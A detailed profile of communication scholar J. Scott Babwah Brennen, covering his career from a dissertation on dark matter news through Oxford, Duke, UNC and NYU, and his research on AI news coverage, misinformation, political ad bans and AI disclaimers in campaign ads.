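# J. Scott Brennen: career and research, from the Reuters Institute at Oxford to the Center on Technology Policy

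## Career: from science communication to technology policy

J. Scott Brennen, who now publishes as Scott Babwah Brennen, is an American communication scholar who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), a research group that studies how governments, especially US states, regulate digital technology. He studied chemistry as an undergraduate, earned a doctorate in media and communication, and for some years researched how science news reaches the public. That work led him to study misinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not it is meant to deceive) and then legislation on social media, political advertising and generative AI.

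Anyone looking for his publications needs to search for both "Brennen" and "Babwah Brennen." His dissertation and Oxford work are under J. Scott Brennen. Biographies from his time at Duke University onward add "Babwah" and sometimes drop the initial. His contributor page at the legal-affairs site Lawfare gives his name as J. Scott Babwah Brennen.

### Chemistry, Kuhn and dark matter

Brennen called his path "somewhat unusual" in the Duke Initiative for Science & Society's *Meet Dr. Scott Brennen*, an interview from the time he joined Duke. While studying chemistry at Grinnell College in Iowa, he read Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and realized he would rather study science than practice it. Kuhn argues that scientists mostly solve puzzles within a shared framework until the failures pile up and a new framework replaces it. After Grinnell, Brennen taught high school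 chemistry in northern Mozambique with the US Peace Corps. He then moved to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), where he completed a master's degree in mass communication and a doctorate at the journalism school, now named the Hussman School. He received the doctorate in 2018, according to the dissertation's title page and the Reuters Institute's *Dr. J. Scott Brennen*, his Oxford staff profile.

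Brennen's (2018) dissertation, *Science in Pieces*, supervised by Daniel Kreiss, followed public information about experiments for the "direct detection" of dark matter, the unseen substance that makes up as much as 27 percent of the universe. These experiments try to register dark matter particles with very sensitive instruments. Brennen wanted to know how science communication was changing in the digital media environment, what alters information about dark matter between the laboratory and the reader, and when those alterations help or do harm. Much research on science communication deals with public controversies such as climate change. Drawing on Kuhn, Brennen thought that ordinary, uncontroversial science might work differently. Dark matter was a convenient case because journalists write about it regularly even though it isn't an election issue.

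He began with news articles about the experiments, then studied the people and organizations behind them. He drew on 62 interviews with physicists, journalists and communication staff, and on a close reading of hundreds of news articles, press releases and internal documents. Two chapters deal with the scientific collaborations, two with the communication offices of national laboratories and two with news outlets.

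The opening case illustrates what he found. On October 30, 2013, the Large Underground Xenon experiment (LUX) gathered journalists and politicians at a former gold mine in South Dakota to announce that it had detected no dark matter. The organizers deliberately called the event a "seminar". Their press release passed over the null result and presented LUX as the most sensitive dark matter detector in the world. Both of the experiment's spokespersons told Brennen that the collaboration expected an announcement that month to help its bid for the next round of federal funding, which it later won. Scientists and press officers had negotiated the release line by line, but many member institutions then rewrote it to give their own researchers more prominence. A tweet meant to summarize the finding was so condensed that a reader could think dark matter had been detected. Every quotation in a story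 on the website Universe Today came from a single laboratory's version of the release.

Brennen accepted that science journalism has to simplify. He drew on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who described science as a chain of representations, each less complex than the one before, that preserves truth as long as no link is broken. Brennen extended the chain to the public. A reporter who reprinted the LUX physics paper in a newspaper would have failed at the job, because readers need something simpler that they can understand and discuss. He worried about breaks in the chain, and coined the term "deformation" for them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi defines information as data that are well formed, meaningful and true. On that definition, misinformation lacks truth, while deformation is no longer well formed because it consists of fragments taken out of context, each of which may still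 be accurate. Brennen also coined "aggreduction" for assembling new-looking stories from pieces of old ones.

Brennen documents his case well for dark matter, but the dissertation's largest claim, that people now live in a "deformation society" rather than an information society, goes well beyond the evidence. Interviews about one branch of physics cannot establish how political news breaks apart, and Brennen himself said that a suggested link between deformation and conspiracy theories was outside the project's scope.

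### The Oxford programme

After his doctorate, Brennen became a postdoctoral research fellow at the University of Oxford, jointly at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism and the Oxford Internet Institute. There he led research for the Oxford Martin Programme on Misinformation, Science and Media.

The Oxford Martin School, which supports research on global problems across the university, funded the programme with an award of £844,510, according to the grant record in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Misinformation, Science and Media* (2018). The Reuters Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute housed the work, and each supplied one of its leaders. The Reuters Institute's *New research project on misinformation, science, and media* (2017) announced an initial run of three years, but the programme lasted from 2018 to 2023, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin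 Programme on Misinformation, Science and Media*. Richard Fletcher notes in *Misinformation, Science and Media* that the BBC World Service later added support as part of the Trusted News Initiative. This may be part of the reason the programme ran longer than planned. Brennen left well before it ended.

Philip Howard, professor of internet studies at the Oxford Internet Institute, came to the programme from studying computational propaganda, the use of automated accounts and algorithms to steer public opinion. When the Oxford Martin School (2017) launched the programme, Howard said it would start by trying to understand how social media campaigns "can derail sensible public policy conversations". The plan was to find out whether such campaigns aimed advertising at citizens when scientific expertise would normally inform a policy decision, and how far fake accounts spread the message. Rasmus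 Kleis Nielsen, professor of political communication and then director of research at the Reuters Institute, had long studied news organizations, with much of that work comparing countries. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Rasmus Kleis Nielsen* (2020), Nielsen, by then the institute's director, described the project as a study of how science is "refracted through both social and news media". He has since moved to the University of Copenhagen.

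Howard and Nielsen saw that misinformation researchers had concentrated on elections and candidates and paid less attention to science, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *MSM Extended Abstract* (2018) explains. The programme therefore examined how public understanding of science varies between countries with different media habits, how misinformation campaigns affect what people learn, and what scientists, journalists and policymakers could do better. Brennen's training suited the job because he had just spent years studying how science gets from the laboratory to the newspaper, but the subjects were new to him and far more contested than dark matter. At Oxford he wrote about news coverage of AI and cultured meat, and about false claims concerning COVID-19.

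His advice to policymakers at this stage was general. In February 2019 he gave the keynote at a workshop of the European Science-Media Hub, a service of the European Parliament. In an interview for the Hub, *Scott Brennen* (2019), he said there was no "silver bullet" against misinformation. He wanted schools to teach people to judge what they read, and fact-checkers and researchers to share the work so that it did not fall on the audience alone.

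### Duke, UNC and Matt Perault

Brennen joined Duke University in November 2020 as senior policy associate at its Center on Science & Technology Policy. Duke's interview with him gives only the month, but in it he mentions plans to study the Facebook and Google bans on political advertising in the last days of the 2020 election. The CYBERSEC Forum's *Scott Brennen*, a speaker biography for a 2020 conference, still lists him at Oxford. He held the Duke post for about a year and a half, between his jobs at Oxford and UNC. Some short biographies list those two jobs without Duke between them, but Tech Policy Press' *Scott Babwah Brennen* gives the correct order.

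At Duke he began working with Matt Perault, who directed the center from its opening in October 2019. Perault, a lawyer with degrees from Brown, Duke and Harvard, had been counsel to the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the 2008 bank rescue. He then became a director of public policy at Facebook, where he led global policy planning on competition, law enforcement and human rights, and oversaw policy for WhatsApp, the virtual-reality company Oculus and Facebook's AI research group. In the Duke Initiative for Science & Society's *Duke Launches Center to Explore Science and Technology Policy*, Perault said a university could help by "translating concerns about our technology services into concrete policy options". The center also took on SciPol.org, a website that tracked legislation, regulation and court judgments.

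Brennen meant to continue his research on misinformation and public ideas about AI, but unlike at Oxford, most of his duties now concerned policy. They included work on the advertising bans and the rise of right-wing social platforms, events that brought researchers together with officials and companies, and teaching.

Both men then moved to UNC, where the Center on Technology Policy opened on April 21, 2022, within the School of Information and Library Science. Perault was director and professor of the practice, a title for teachers who come from a profession. Brennen was head of online expression policy and responsible for research on online speech, misinformation and political advertising. A later biography, *Scott Babwah Brennen*, on the site of the International Panel on the Information Environment, adds state policy to the list, the direction in which his work was moving.

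Staff at a center of this sort read bills, laws and court rulings and set out what a legislature could lawfully do, though they have no power to make rules themselves. They publish while the question is still open, usually faster than an academic journal would. UNC-Chapel Hill's *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet* promised policy briefs, podcasts and research papers for lawmakers and the public, along with training for students who wanted careers in the field. The center's first publication, released at the launch, was a guide by Perault and Brennen for state lawmakers on regulating online content. The UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *New UNC Center on Technology Policy* announced the first public event, on April 29, and its invited guests: a Virginia state legislator, a UNC law professor, a civil-liberties advocate and Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a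 trade association of internet companies.

Technology companies paid for much of this work. UNC listed the center's funders as Amazon, Apple, a Cisco research fund, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Zoom, and the Knight, Charles Koch and Tides foundations. Several of those companies run the platforms whose regulation the center studied. In *About the Center on Technology Policy*, the staff pledged to disclose all donors and to refuse money tied to promised positions or advocacy, and described the substance of their work as independent of its funders. Readers have good reason to want to know who paid, but a funder's interest in a subject does not show that its money changed a finding.

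While at UNC, Perault also worked as a technology policy consultant at Open Water Strategies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Matt Perault* lists this job alongside his university posts, and the UNC center's staff page also mentioned his consulting. Brennen's biographies from the same period list no such work.

### New York University

Brennen became director of the NYU center sometime in 2024. At the start of that year TechTank (2024), a Brookings Institution podcast, still introduced him as UNC staff. By December he was at NYU. He returned to the podcast in January 2025 as the NYU director, though he still called North Carolina "my state" (Brookings, 2025).

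The NYU center is best understood as a continuation of the UNC center. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers passed 200+ tech laws in ’24, report finds* (2024) described it as "until recently housed" at UNC. Brennen and Perault (2023) surveyed that year's new state laws at UNC in *The State of State Technology Policy*, and the NYU center presented its December 2024 edition as the third in the same series. The center also kept its name, so "the Center on Technology Policy" can refer to the center at either university, depending on the date.

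The center's leadership changed. Perault became head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. According to the firm's biography of him at a16z, he oversees its AI policy strategy and helps the companies it has invested in deal with AI policy. He remained affiliated with the center, as a fellow according to that biography and as a senior fellow according to Lawfare's *Matt Perault*. He co-wrote the 2023 survey with Brennen, but the two that followed do not list him as an author.

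Brennen's main partner at NYU has been Zeve Sanderson, executive director of the university's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), which studies how social media affects politics and publishes the policy center's reports. Brennen and Sanderson wrote the first NYU edition, *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), with Anna Vinals Musquera, Pau Torres Pagés and Lena Pothier. Brennen wrote the next edition, *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025), with Lama Mohammed, Afnan Abbassi, Aizaz Bokhari and, again, Vinals Musquera.

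Between these annual surveys the center publishes shorter pieces, many of them on questions that legislators might face in the coming session. For 2025, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *Scott Babwah Brennen* lists an analysis of public utility commissions, the state bodies that regulate electricity, as unexpected regulators of AI. Another piece advises lawmakers on age-check rules drafted before chatbots became common. Others argue for independent access to TikTok's data and for more openness about AI-generated political advertising. Brennen is also credited on an August 2025 essay arguing that misinformation researchers had overstated the role of online misinformation in politics, a striking position for someone who had led an Oxford programme on the subject.

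Less is public about the NYU center's funding than about its predecessor's. Pluribus News reported that it receives money from foundations and the technology industry, but did not name donors. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *Funding* lists CSMaP's own funders but does not identify who funds Brennen's center. Most of those listed are foundations, including Knight and Charles Koch, which had also supported the UNC center. Under CSMaP's rule for its own research grants, no funder has the right to block publication.

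## Research on AI in the news and on misinformation

The physicists in Brennen's dissertation hoped good publicity would help them win a grant. When he turned to studying artificial intelligence, many of the people talking to reporters had products to sell. In his main work on AI in the news, he examines what happens to public debate when those people do most of the talking.

### An industry-led debate

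In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) examined eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. They published the results that December as a Reuters Institute factsheet, a short research report. They counted the articles' sources and pegs, the events or concerns that prompted outlets to run them. They also read the coverage closely to see how it described AI and what it led readers to expect.

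According to *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the Reuters Institute's press release for the factsheet, nearly 60 percent of the articles dealt with new industry products, announcements or initiatives. These ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Industry supplied a third of the sources, most of them chief executives or other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as universities supplied and six times as many as government, which implies roughly 17 percent for academics and 5 or 6 percent for government. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

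The press release gives the 33 percent figure as the share of articles "based on industry sources", while Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later account for the Reuters Institute, gives it as the share of unique sources who came from industry. Nielsen's version is correct. He co-wrote the factsheet, and its abstract states that "a plurality of sources originate from industry", which fits a figure of one third. The difference matters because an article quoting one executive and three professors adds one industry source and three academic sources to a count of sources, but might still be classed as industry-based in a count of articles.

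The right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while the left-leaning ones gave more space to discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. Brennen and his co-authors took this as a sign that AI was becoming a partisan issue. Later research offers only uneven support. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a similar split between fairness on the left and competitiveness on the center-right, but the study it cites compared the New York Times with the Guardian, neither of which is center-right. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) lists the 2018 factsheet among several studies of political leaning and calls their results mixed.

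The factsheet's boldest conclusion is that news coverage undercuts the role of public action on AI. Its reasoning is roughly as follows. If a product launch is the reason for a story, the obvious person to quote is someone from the company, who has an interest in presenting the product as valuable. In 2018 companies were offering AI as an answer to everything from cancer to coffee delivery, and journalists rarely asked whether it was the best answer or mentioned that experts disagreed about its effects. Readers therefore saw AI presented as something companies make and customers buy, and seldom read about what governments should do about it.

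The counts support the first half of this argument much better than the second, because they show who got heard. Brennen and his colleagues did not survey readers or trace any minister's or regulator's decision back to the coverage, so "undercuts" describes what the articles left out and does not measure an effect. Counting sources also cannot distinguish a reporter who repeats an executive's claim from one who quotes it to criticize it. Musk's 12 percent, for example, can hardly all be promotion, because in 2018 he was warning loudly that AI was dangerous. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* does cite European survey data in which differences in media framing correlate with differences in public opinion. This is suggestive, but people also choose newspapers that already match their views.

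Technology news does not always rely on companies as heavily as AI coverage does. Scientists also had a prominent voice in coverage of nanotechnology, as Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) note in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*.

When the factsheet came out, Brennen partly blamed economic disruption in the news business and cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. He then studied the reporters themselves in *Balancing Product Reviews, Traffic Targets, and Industry Criticism* (2020), which looks at how technology journalism works in practice in the UK. The title lists the competing demands of the job, and two of them, product reviews and traffic targets, give a newsroom good reason to run a quick story about a new gadget.

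### Pseudo-artificial general intelligence

The closer reading of the coverage grew into a journal article, *What to expect when you're expecting robots* (2022), by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen. It draws on the sociology of expectations, a field that studies how predictions affect events before anyone knows whether they are correct. A confident forecast about a technology can attract investors, lead a ministry to fund research and make rival firms afraid of being left behind. It can help bring about the future it describes, or at least direct a lot of money toward it. On this view, a newspaper that repeats a forecast also has some influence on the outcome.

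Brennen and his co-authors were interested in the forecast that AI would soon spread through nearly every area of social life. They identified two ways news outlets build up such expectations. One is the choice of sources, since a chief executive asked about the future of AI will tend to describe the future the company is working toward. The other is comparing AI to something familiar. Few readers can judge an unfamiliar technology directly, so the comparison gives them a sense of how big a change to expect. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, quotes a remark that combines the two, in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calls AI "more profound than electricity or fire".

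The article argues that together these techniques create the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means a single system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. No such system existed in 2018. There were image classifiers that looked for tumors, programs that managed electricity use and machines that delivered coffee, and success at one of these tasks was no evidence about the others. But the news called them all "AI", so a reader could easily picture one technology, or a family of closely related ones, "capable of solving nearly any problem". Nielsen later cited David Reid, a computer scientist at Liverpool Hope University, who also complained that the media think of AI "as a single entity".

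The article predates today's general-purpose models, which change its argument considerably. A single model can now write software, interpret images, prove theorems and draft a legal letter. A reporter who describes such a model as one technology with many uses is correct, and the "pseudo" no longer applies. The expectation that AI would spread widely through society has also largely come true, so an account that treated that expectation mainly as a creation of newspapers would now miss a lot.

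The concept still applies to more specific mistakes. Many products sold as AI remain narrow, and a chatbot's success in mathematics is little evidence of whether a company's hiring software picks good candidates. Even a very capable model may be the wrong tool for a problem whose causes are political. The sociology of expectations also doesn't depend on forecasts being false. An accurate prediction from an interested party still influences investment and policy, so it makes sense to ask who made it.

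Researchers have since studied a related habit, describing language models as if they had human minds. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 English-language articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Such descriptions appeared but did not dominate, and they varied more between outlets than between regions. Like the error of lumping separate tools together, this one can make a product seem more capable than it is.

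### Later studies of AI coverage

Much of the research that followed the factsheet reached similar conclusions. Nielsen cites a Canadian study that found technology news "techno-optimistic" and short of critical voices, and a review of 30 published studies, most of which found positive evaluations and an economic framing. Most of that work covers the years before chatbots became popular.

Zai and her or his co-authors set out to test the 2018 result in more countries.

 

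Zai and colleagues analyzed articles published from November 2020 to November 2022, ending about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, in one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US. Based on the factsheet, they expected business voices to dominate and scientists to appear less often. Business was prominent, but so were scientists, and journalists supplied much of the context. The other findings were more familiar, with stories of progress and economic benefit dominating, mostly in favor of AI, and ethics getting little attention.

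They also compared hand coding with software that picks out names, and found that the software overstated the role of politicians because articles often name people without quoting them. Musk's 12 percent in the factsheet may overstate his role for the same reason, since it counts references to him rather than quotations.

Lüders and colleagues studied articles about text-generating AI published in ten German newspapers between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and April 2024. Scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often, which seems to contradict the British result. But the researchers also distinguished people who can build an AI system from people who study how such systems work and where they fail. The builders' practical, business-related expertise was more common, and independent assessments of the technology were scarce. The German papers therefore had a better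 balance of professions than the British ones, but much of Brennen's original concern still applies.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, the most recent of these studies, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the implied lesson of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories stood out for their caution, with lessons about risk, greed, bias and exploitation. This seems at first to conflict with the other studies' picture of reporters passing on company claims.

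Piper and Pearman compared these articles with 4,000 others that were not mainly about AI. In their statistical model, a North American article about AI had a 33 percent chance of being negative, against 41 percent for a North American article about something else. In the other regions, the figure for AI articles was 13 to 15 percent. North American journalism is thus more negative in general, and it covered AI somewhat less negatively than other subjects. When they adjusted for this general tone, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. Their findings limit how far one can extend the 2018 result but do not overturn it, because they included no British outlets and did not count sources, and an article that quotes several executives can still end with a warning.

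Executives remain prominent in news coverage of AI. The media-monitoring firm Carma, in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), analyzed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that OpenAI's Sam Altman received 33 percent of the coverage given to AI leaders and Musk 27 percent. Because these are shares of the coverage of leaders, not of all AI articles, they don't show whether Musk has become more prominent since 2018.

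### Misinformation, from COVID-19 to a quarrel with the field

For *Types, Sources, and Claims of COVID-19 Misinformation* (2020), the Oxford team of Brennen, Felix Simon, Howard and Nielsen analyzed 225 English-language claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading between January and March 2020. Only 38 percent were complete fabrications. Another 59 percent twisted existing, often true information or put it in a misleading context, which is close to what Brennen's dissertation called deformation. Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people made 20 percent of the claims but attracted 69 percent of the social media engagement. The sample contains only claims that fact-checkers chose to check, so it cannot show how common false claims were overall.

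In 2023, Brennen and Jing Zeng published *Misinformation*, an article about the concept, in the journal Internet Policy Review. In the essay *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?*, first published in the magazine Noema, Sanderson and Brennen (2025) argue that the concept led researchers astray and that the field overstated the role of online misinformation in politics. They include themselves among the researchers who spent years measuring how well corrections work.

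They write that the field sorted information into true and false, assumed that false information was dangerous because it persuaded people, and concluded that the remedy was to correct it. They bring together three criticisms of this approach. The first is that misinformation is hard to define, because during a war or an epidemic the truth may not yet be known. Platforms spent months removing posts claiming that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, a theory that intelligence officials now consider credible.

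Sanderson and Brennen next consider how common misinformation is. Russia's Internet Research Agency put about 80,000 pieces of content on Facebook between 2015 and 2017 and reached an estimated 126 million people. Over roughly the same period, American users saw more than 11 trillion posts from Facebook pages. The comparison is a little loose, because the first figure counts posts and the second counts views. But even if each of those 126 million people had seen a hundred of the Russian posts, that would equal only about 0.1 percent of the 11 trillion views. Sanderson and Brennen also cite a study that put fake news at 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet. Broader definitions, or a focus on a single platform, raise the share to around 5 to 10 percent.

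Their last criticism is that the people who see most of this material tend to be committed partisans who sought it out, so what they read may be more a result of their beliefs than a cause. Sanderson and Brennen accept that the material may still make such people more extreme. They apply the same reasoning to AI-generated election content, which they think mostly appealed to opinions people already held in 2024.

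This was at most a partial change of mind for Brennen. While at Oxford, he had already reported in *Misinformation*, an overview for the Reuters Institute, that problematic websites in France and Italy reached only a small fraction of the audience of established news sites, although a few drew more Facebook interactions than some established outlets did.

The essay is weaker on whether the field's efforts failed. Sanderson and Brennen point out that election denial and vaccine skepticism persist, but concede that things might have been worse without the work. Platforms also cut back their moderation during the same years, which makes it hard to tell whether the efforts were ineffective or were not kept up.

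Other researchers see a larger danger, though mostly not in direct reply to the essay. In *A short history of misinformation-at-scale and efforts to mitigate it*, Joan Donovan argues that platforms that depend on advertising and engagement are built in a way that lets politicians, journalists and celebrities amplify falsehoods. On this account, the problem is systemic, so low average exposure is little comfort. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, describes how political elites pick up online claims, lend them credibility and give them political consequences, whether or not they are true. Her example from January 2026 is a viral video about Somali daycares that triggered federal action. There is disagreement even within NYU. In April 2024, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights published *The Facts on Misinformation*, which challenged a New Yorker essay that had urged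 readers to worry less.

DiResta's point is the hardest for Sanderson and Brennen to answer, because a false claim can influence an official without persuading the public. Figures on the average person's media diet don't measure this influence. Their own best example is similar. When Donald Trump repeated the false story that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, fact-checkers promptly corrected it, and JD Vance defended it as a way to get media attention. The story put immigration at the center of the news regardless of how many people believed it. The essay makes a good case that researchers overestimated mass persuasion, but its broader claim about misinformation's role in politics needs evidence on officials and the news agenda, which exposure studies do not provide.

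Sanderson and Brennen see the Springfield case as a reason to spend less effort on corrections and more on giving people information they need. They describe a WhatsApp group in South Florida where Hispanic residents could ask, for instance, how to get a mammogram without adequate insurance. They are also interested in "middleware", independent software that would let users choose how a platform selects and orders their posts. They hoped the coalition that had formed around misinformation could continue this work, but it was already breaking up. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the US Information Integrity Field*, Jackson (2025) described a field in disarray since January of that year, after the US government closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, and technology companies stalled or reversed their own efforts.

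## Research on AI in political advertising

Well before Brennen questioned the fight against misinformation as a whole, he studied two attempts to keep it out of political advertising: the big online platforms' pause on political ads around the 2020 election, and later state requirements to label ads made with AI. He found little evidence that either measure prevented deception, and some evidence that both burdened campaigns that had not deceived anyone.

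### The 2020 advertising bans

Facebook and Google together received more than 77 percent of spending on digital political ads. Facebook stopped accepting new ones on October 27, 2020, a week before the election, though campaigns could keep running ads it had already approved and shown at least once. After November 4, both companies refused all ads on politics and social issues until mid-December, which disrupted the campaign for Georgia's two Senate runoffs on January 5. Twitter, TikTok, Spotify and others had banned political ads months earlier.

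At Duke, Brennen and Perault (2021) first explained in *Breaking Blackout Black Boxes* that such bans were hard to study, largely because data were missing. Campaigns report what they pay an advertising agency but not where the agency places the ads, and agencies handled as much as 93 percent of the spending. The main report that July, *The Only People that Got Hurt Were the Small Guys* (Brennen and Perault, 2021), therefore combined several imperfect sources. Brennen and Perault interviewed 22 people, most of them strategists, campaign staff and candidates, and used federal spending records, a database of fact-checks and the platforms' ad archives. From the archives, they drew the ads of House candidates in a random tenth of districts in 2018 and 2020.

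Facebook had said its ban would give fact-checkers and journalists time to examine ads before the vote, but Brennen and Perault found that hardly any did. PolitiFact's page of checked ads had seven entries by the end of the campaign, and a search of the wider database for the final month turned up nine, none of them about an ad on Facebook. Brennen and Perault did not check the ads' accuracy themselves, so they could not say whether false ads became rarer. Unpaid posts, which most of the strategists considered the bigger problem, stayed up, and campaigns could no longer buy new ads to answer them. The rules also led some campaigns to run vaguer ads, because Facebook would reject an ad saying "today is the last day to vote" if that was false on the day the campaign had to upload it.

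Reported spending on Facebook ads fell 15 percent between the first and second halves of the final month, whereas it had more than doubled over the same period in 2016 and more than quadrupled in 2018. Rich campaigns prepared spare ads in advance or, in Georgia, paid local blogs and influencers, but poor campaigns had fewer options. Wally White, a Democrat who raised $19,287 for a North Carolina Senate race against an incumbent with about $2.1 million, said he learned of the deadline only because a nonprofit was helping him.

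The report's conclusion that the bans hurt Democrats more is less well supported. Democratic candidates in the sample spent 43 percent more on Facebook ads than Republicans in 2020, but much of the other evidence came from interviews, and 13 of the 19 partisan interviewees were Democrats. Brennen and Perault thought the effect on election results was probably small.

An outside count supports their doubts about Facebook's ban. The human rights group Global Witness found that Americans saw more political ads on Facebook in the last week of the campaign than in the week before, according to Axios' *Facebook's pre-election restrictions didn't dent political ad reach* (2020). Facebook had never meant to reduce the total, but the increase shows that campaigns with enough approved ads could still advertise heavily.

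Brennen and Perault recommended that platforms carry political ads in the 2022 midterms and announce any rule changes six months ahead. Carrying the ads suited the companies that sell them, including Perault's former employer, though the report also quotes a strategist who dismissed Facebook's ban as a "vanity play". Brennen and Perault wanted Congress, not the platforms, to take the lead by making it a crime to spread misinformation intended to suppress votes.

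### Regulating the harm instead of the tool

In *The new political ad machine*, Brennen and Perault (2024) reviewed existing research to judge how generative AI might affect political ads. UNC's Center on Technology Policy released the review in December 2023, though the Social Science Research Council's catalog dates it to 2024. Commentators feared that AI would make deceptive ads more numerous, more realistic, better tailored to small groups of voters and more biased. Few AI-made ads existed yet, so Brennen and Perault reasoned from older studies of advertising, misinformation and bias in AI models.

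Those studies suggested that political ads seldom change whom people support, although they can affect turnout and fundraising. Single pieces of online misinformation seldom change minds either. If an ordinary deceptive ad persuades few people, a more realistic version may not persuade many more. The main exception was small races, where voters hardly know the candidates, few other ads compete for attention and reporters pay little attention. The evidence also supported the fear about bias. Research on political disclaimers gave little reason to think that labels or watermarks would have much effect.

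They therefore concluded that lawmakers should regulate electoral harms rather than a technology. Perault and Brennen (2023) wrote in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, a summary for Brookings, that it matters little whether deceptive content comes from an AI model or from Photoshop. Five of their ten recommendations follow from this view, including outlawing voter suppression, funding enforcement of civil rights law and having local governments "flood the zone" with accurate information. The other five would help people learn more, through experiments, public ad archives and a requirement that campaigns report what their advertising vendors spend.

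A law against deceptive ads made by any method would cover fake videos made with AI. AI does make such videos affordable for a candidate for county office who could never have paid a skilled editor, and according to the review, ads are likely to have the most influence in small races. But the lower price is a better argument for enforcing such a law in small races than for a special rule about AI.

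### The 2024 disclaimer experiment

Brennen soon had a chance to test the review's prediction about labels. UNC-Chapel Hill's study listing, *Influence of design elements and disclaimers on user assessment*, lists him as principal investigator of an experiment on labels that disclose generative AI in political ads. By the time the results came out in October 2024, he was at NYU. His co-authors were Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

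More than 1,000 online participants each watched two ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races, set in real districts. The ads carried Michigan's label, Florida's label or no label, and the candidates appeared as Republicans, Democrats or without a party. Participants rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the ads were. They also said whether they would like, share or flag the ads on social media, and what they thought the law should require.

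Michigan's label says the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that never happened, but it doesn't mention AI. Florida's says that all or part of the video was made with "generative artificial intelligence." Brennen told Marketplace in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that people who saw Michigan's label tended to assume ordinary video editing, as did people who saw no label. He thought the word "manipulated" probably influenced viewers too.

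Labels made candidates seem less trustworthy and less appealing, and made viewers more willing to flag the ad. Brennen called the effects "honestly pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label. As many as 37 percent did not recall seeing one, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Ratings fell for candidates of the viewer's own party or of no party, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Brennen suggested that participants already rated the other party's candidates so low that those ratings had little room to fall. He thought the small effects mattered more than they seemed to, because campaigns use ads largely to get their own supporters to vote and give money.

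Brennen was most surprised by the result for attack ads. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label. Adding one lowered the attacker's ratings but did not change the target's. The researchers called this a "backfire effect", a term that reflects the attacker's point of view. Lawmakers who want to discourage deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, might welcome the sponsor's lower ratings, but the label did not help the target.

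Participants nevertheless preferred a rule requiring labels for every use of AI in political ads. They gave the least support to requiring labels only for deceptive uses, the approach most states had taken.

These preferences and penalties give candidates an incentive to hide their use of AI. Suppose a candidate uses AI to remove traffic noise from a video. Under a law like Florida's, which Brennen described as covering all uses, a candidate who adds the label loses a little trust, while a rival who makes the same edit without disclosing it loses nothing unless someone finds out. Disclosure is the better choice only if the label does less harm than the penalty for hiding AI use multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and viewers can't hear that traffic noise has been removed. Labels would then appear mostly on ads from honest campaigns, and viewers might trust unlabeled fakes more than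 they should.

A law like Michigan's exempts campaigns that use AI only to remove noise, but it relies on campaigns that intend to deceive voters to say so. The penalty for labeling an ad was small in the experiment, so even modest enforcement might outweigh it. Campaigns can also avoid the penalty by not using AI, or comply with a label so small that nobody reads it.

### Later studies of labels

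The American Association of Political Consultants, whose members make these ads, has since found a similar penalty. Its foundation produced two versions of an ad for an invented mayoral candidate, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions as they watched. Approval fell sharply when the label appeared, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers paid closer attention but became more skeptical. Labels in large type reduced trust, and many people missed the ones in small type.

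The penalty also appeared on the version without any AI, so the label itself was enough to cause it. It is harder to tell which part of the label was responsible, because the wording combines "manipulated" with "artificial intelligence", two terms that Brennen's experiment had kept apart. Consultants also have a commercial interest in looser labeling rules, but their result is consistent with Brennen's and with a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey, in which voters found candidates less authentic and less trustworthy after seeing an AI disclosure.

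Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) seemed to find the opposite in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some read nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by only 0.11 points between the AI-label and no-label groups, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way. The label did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

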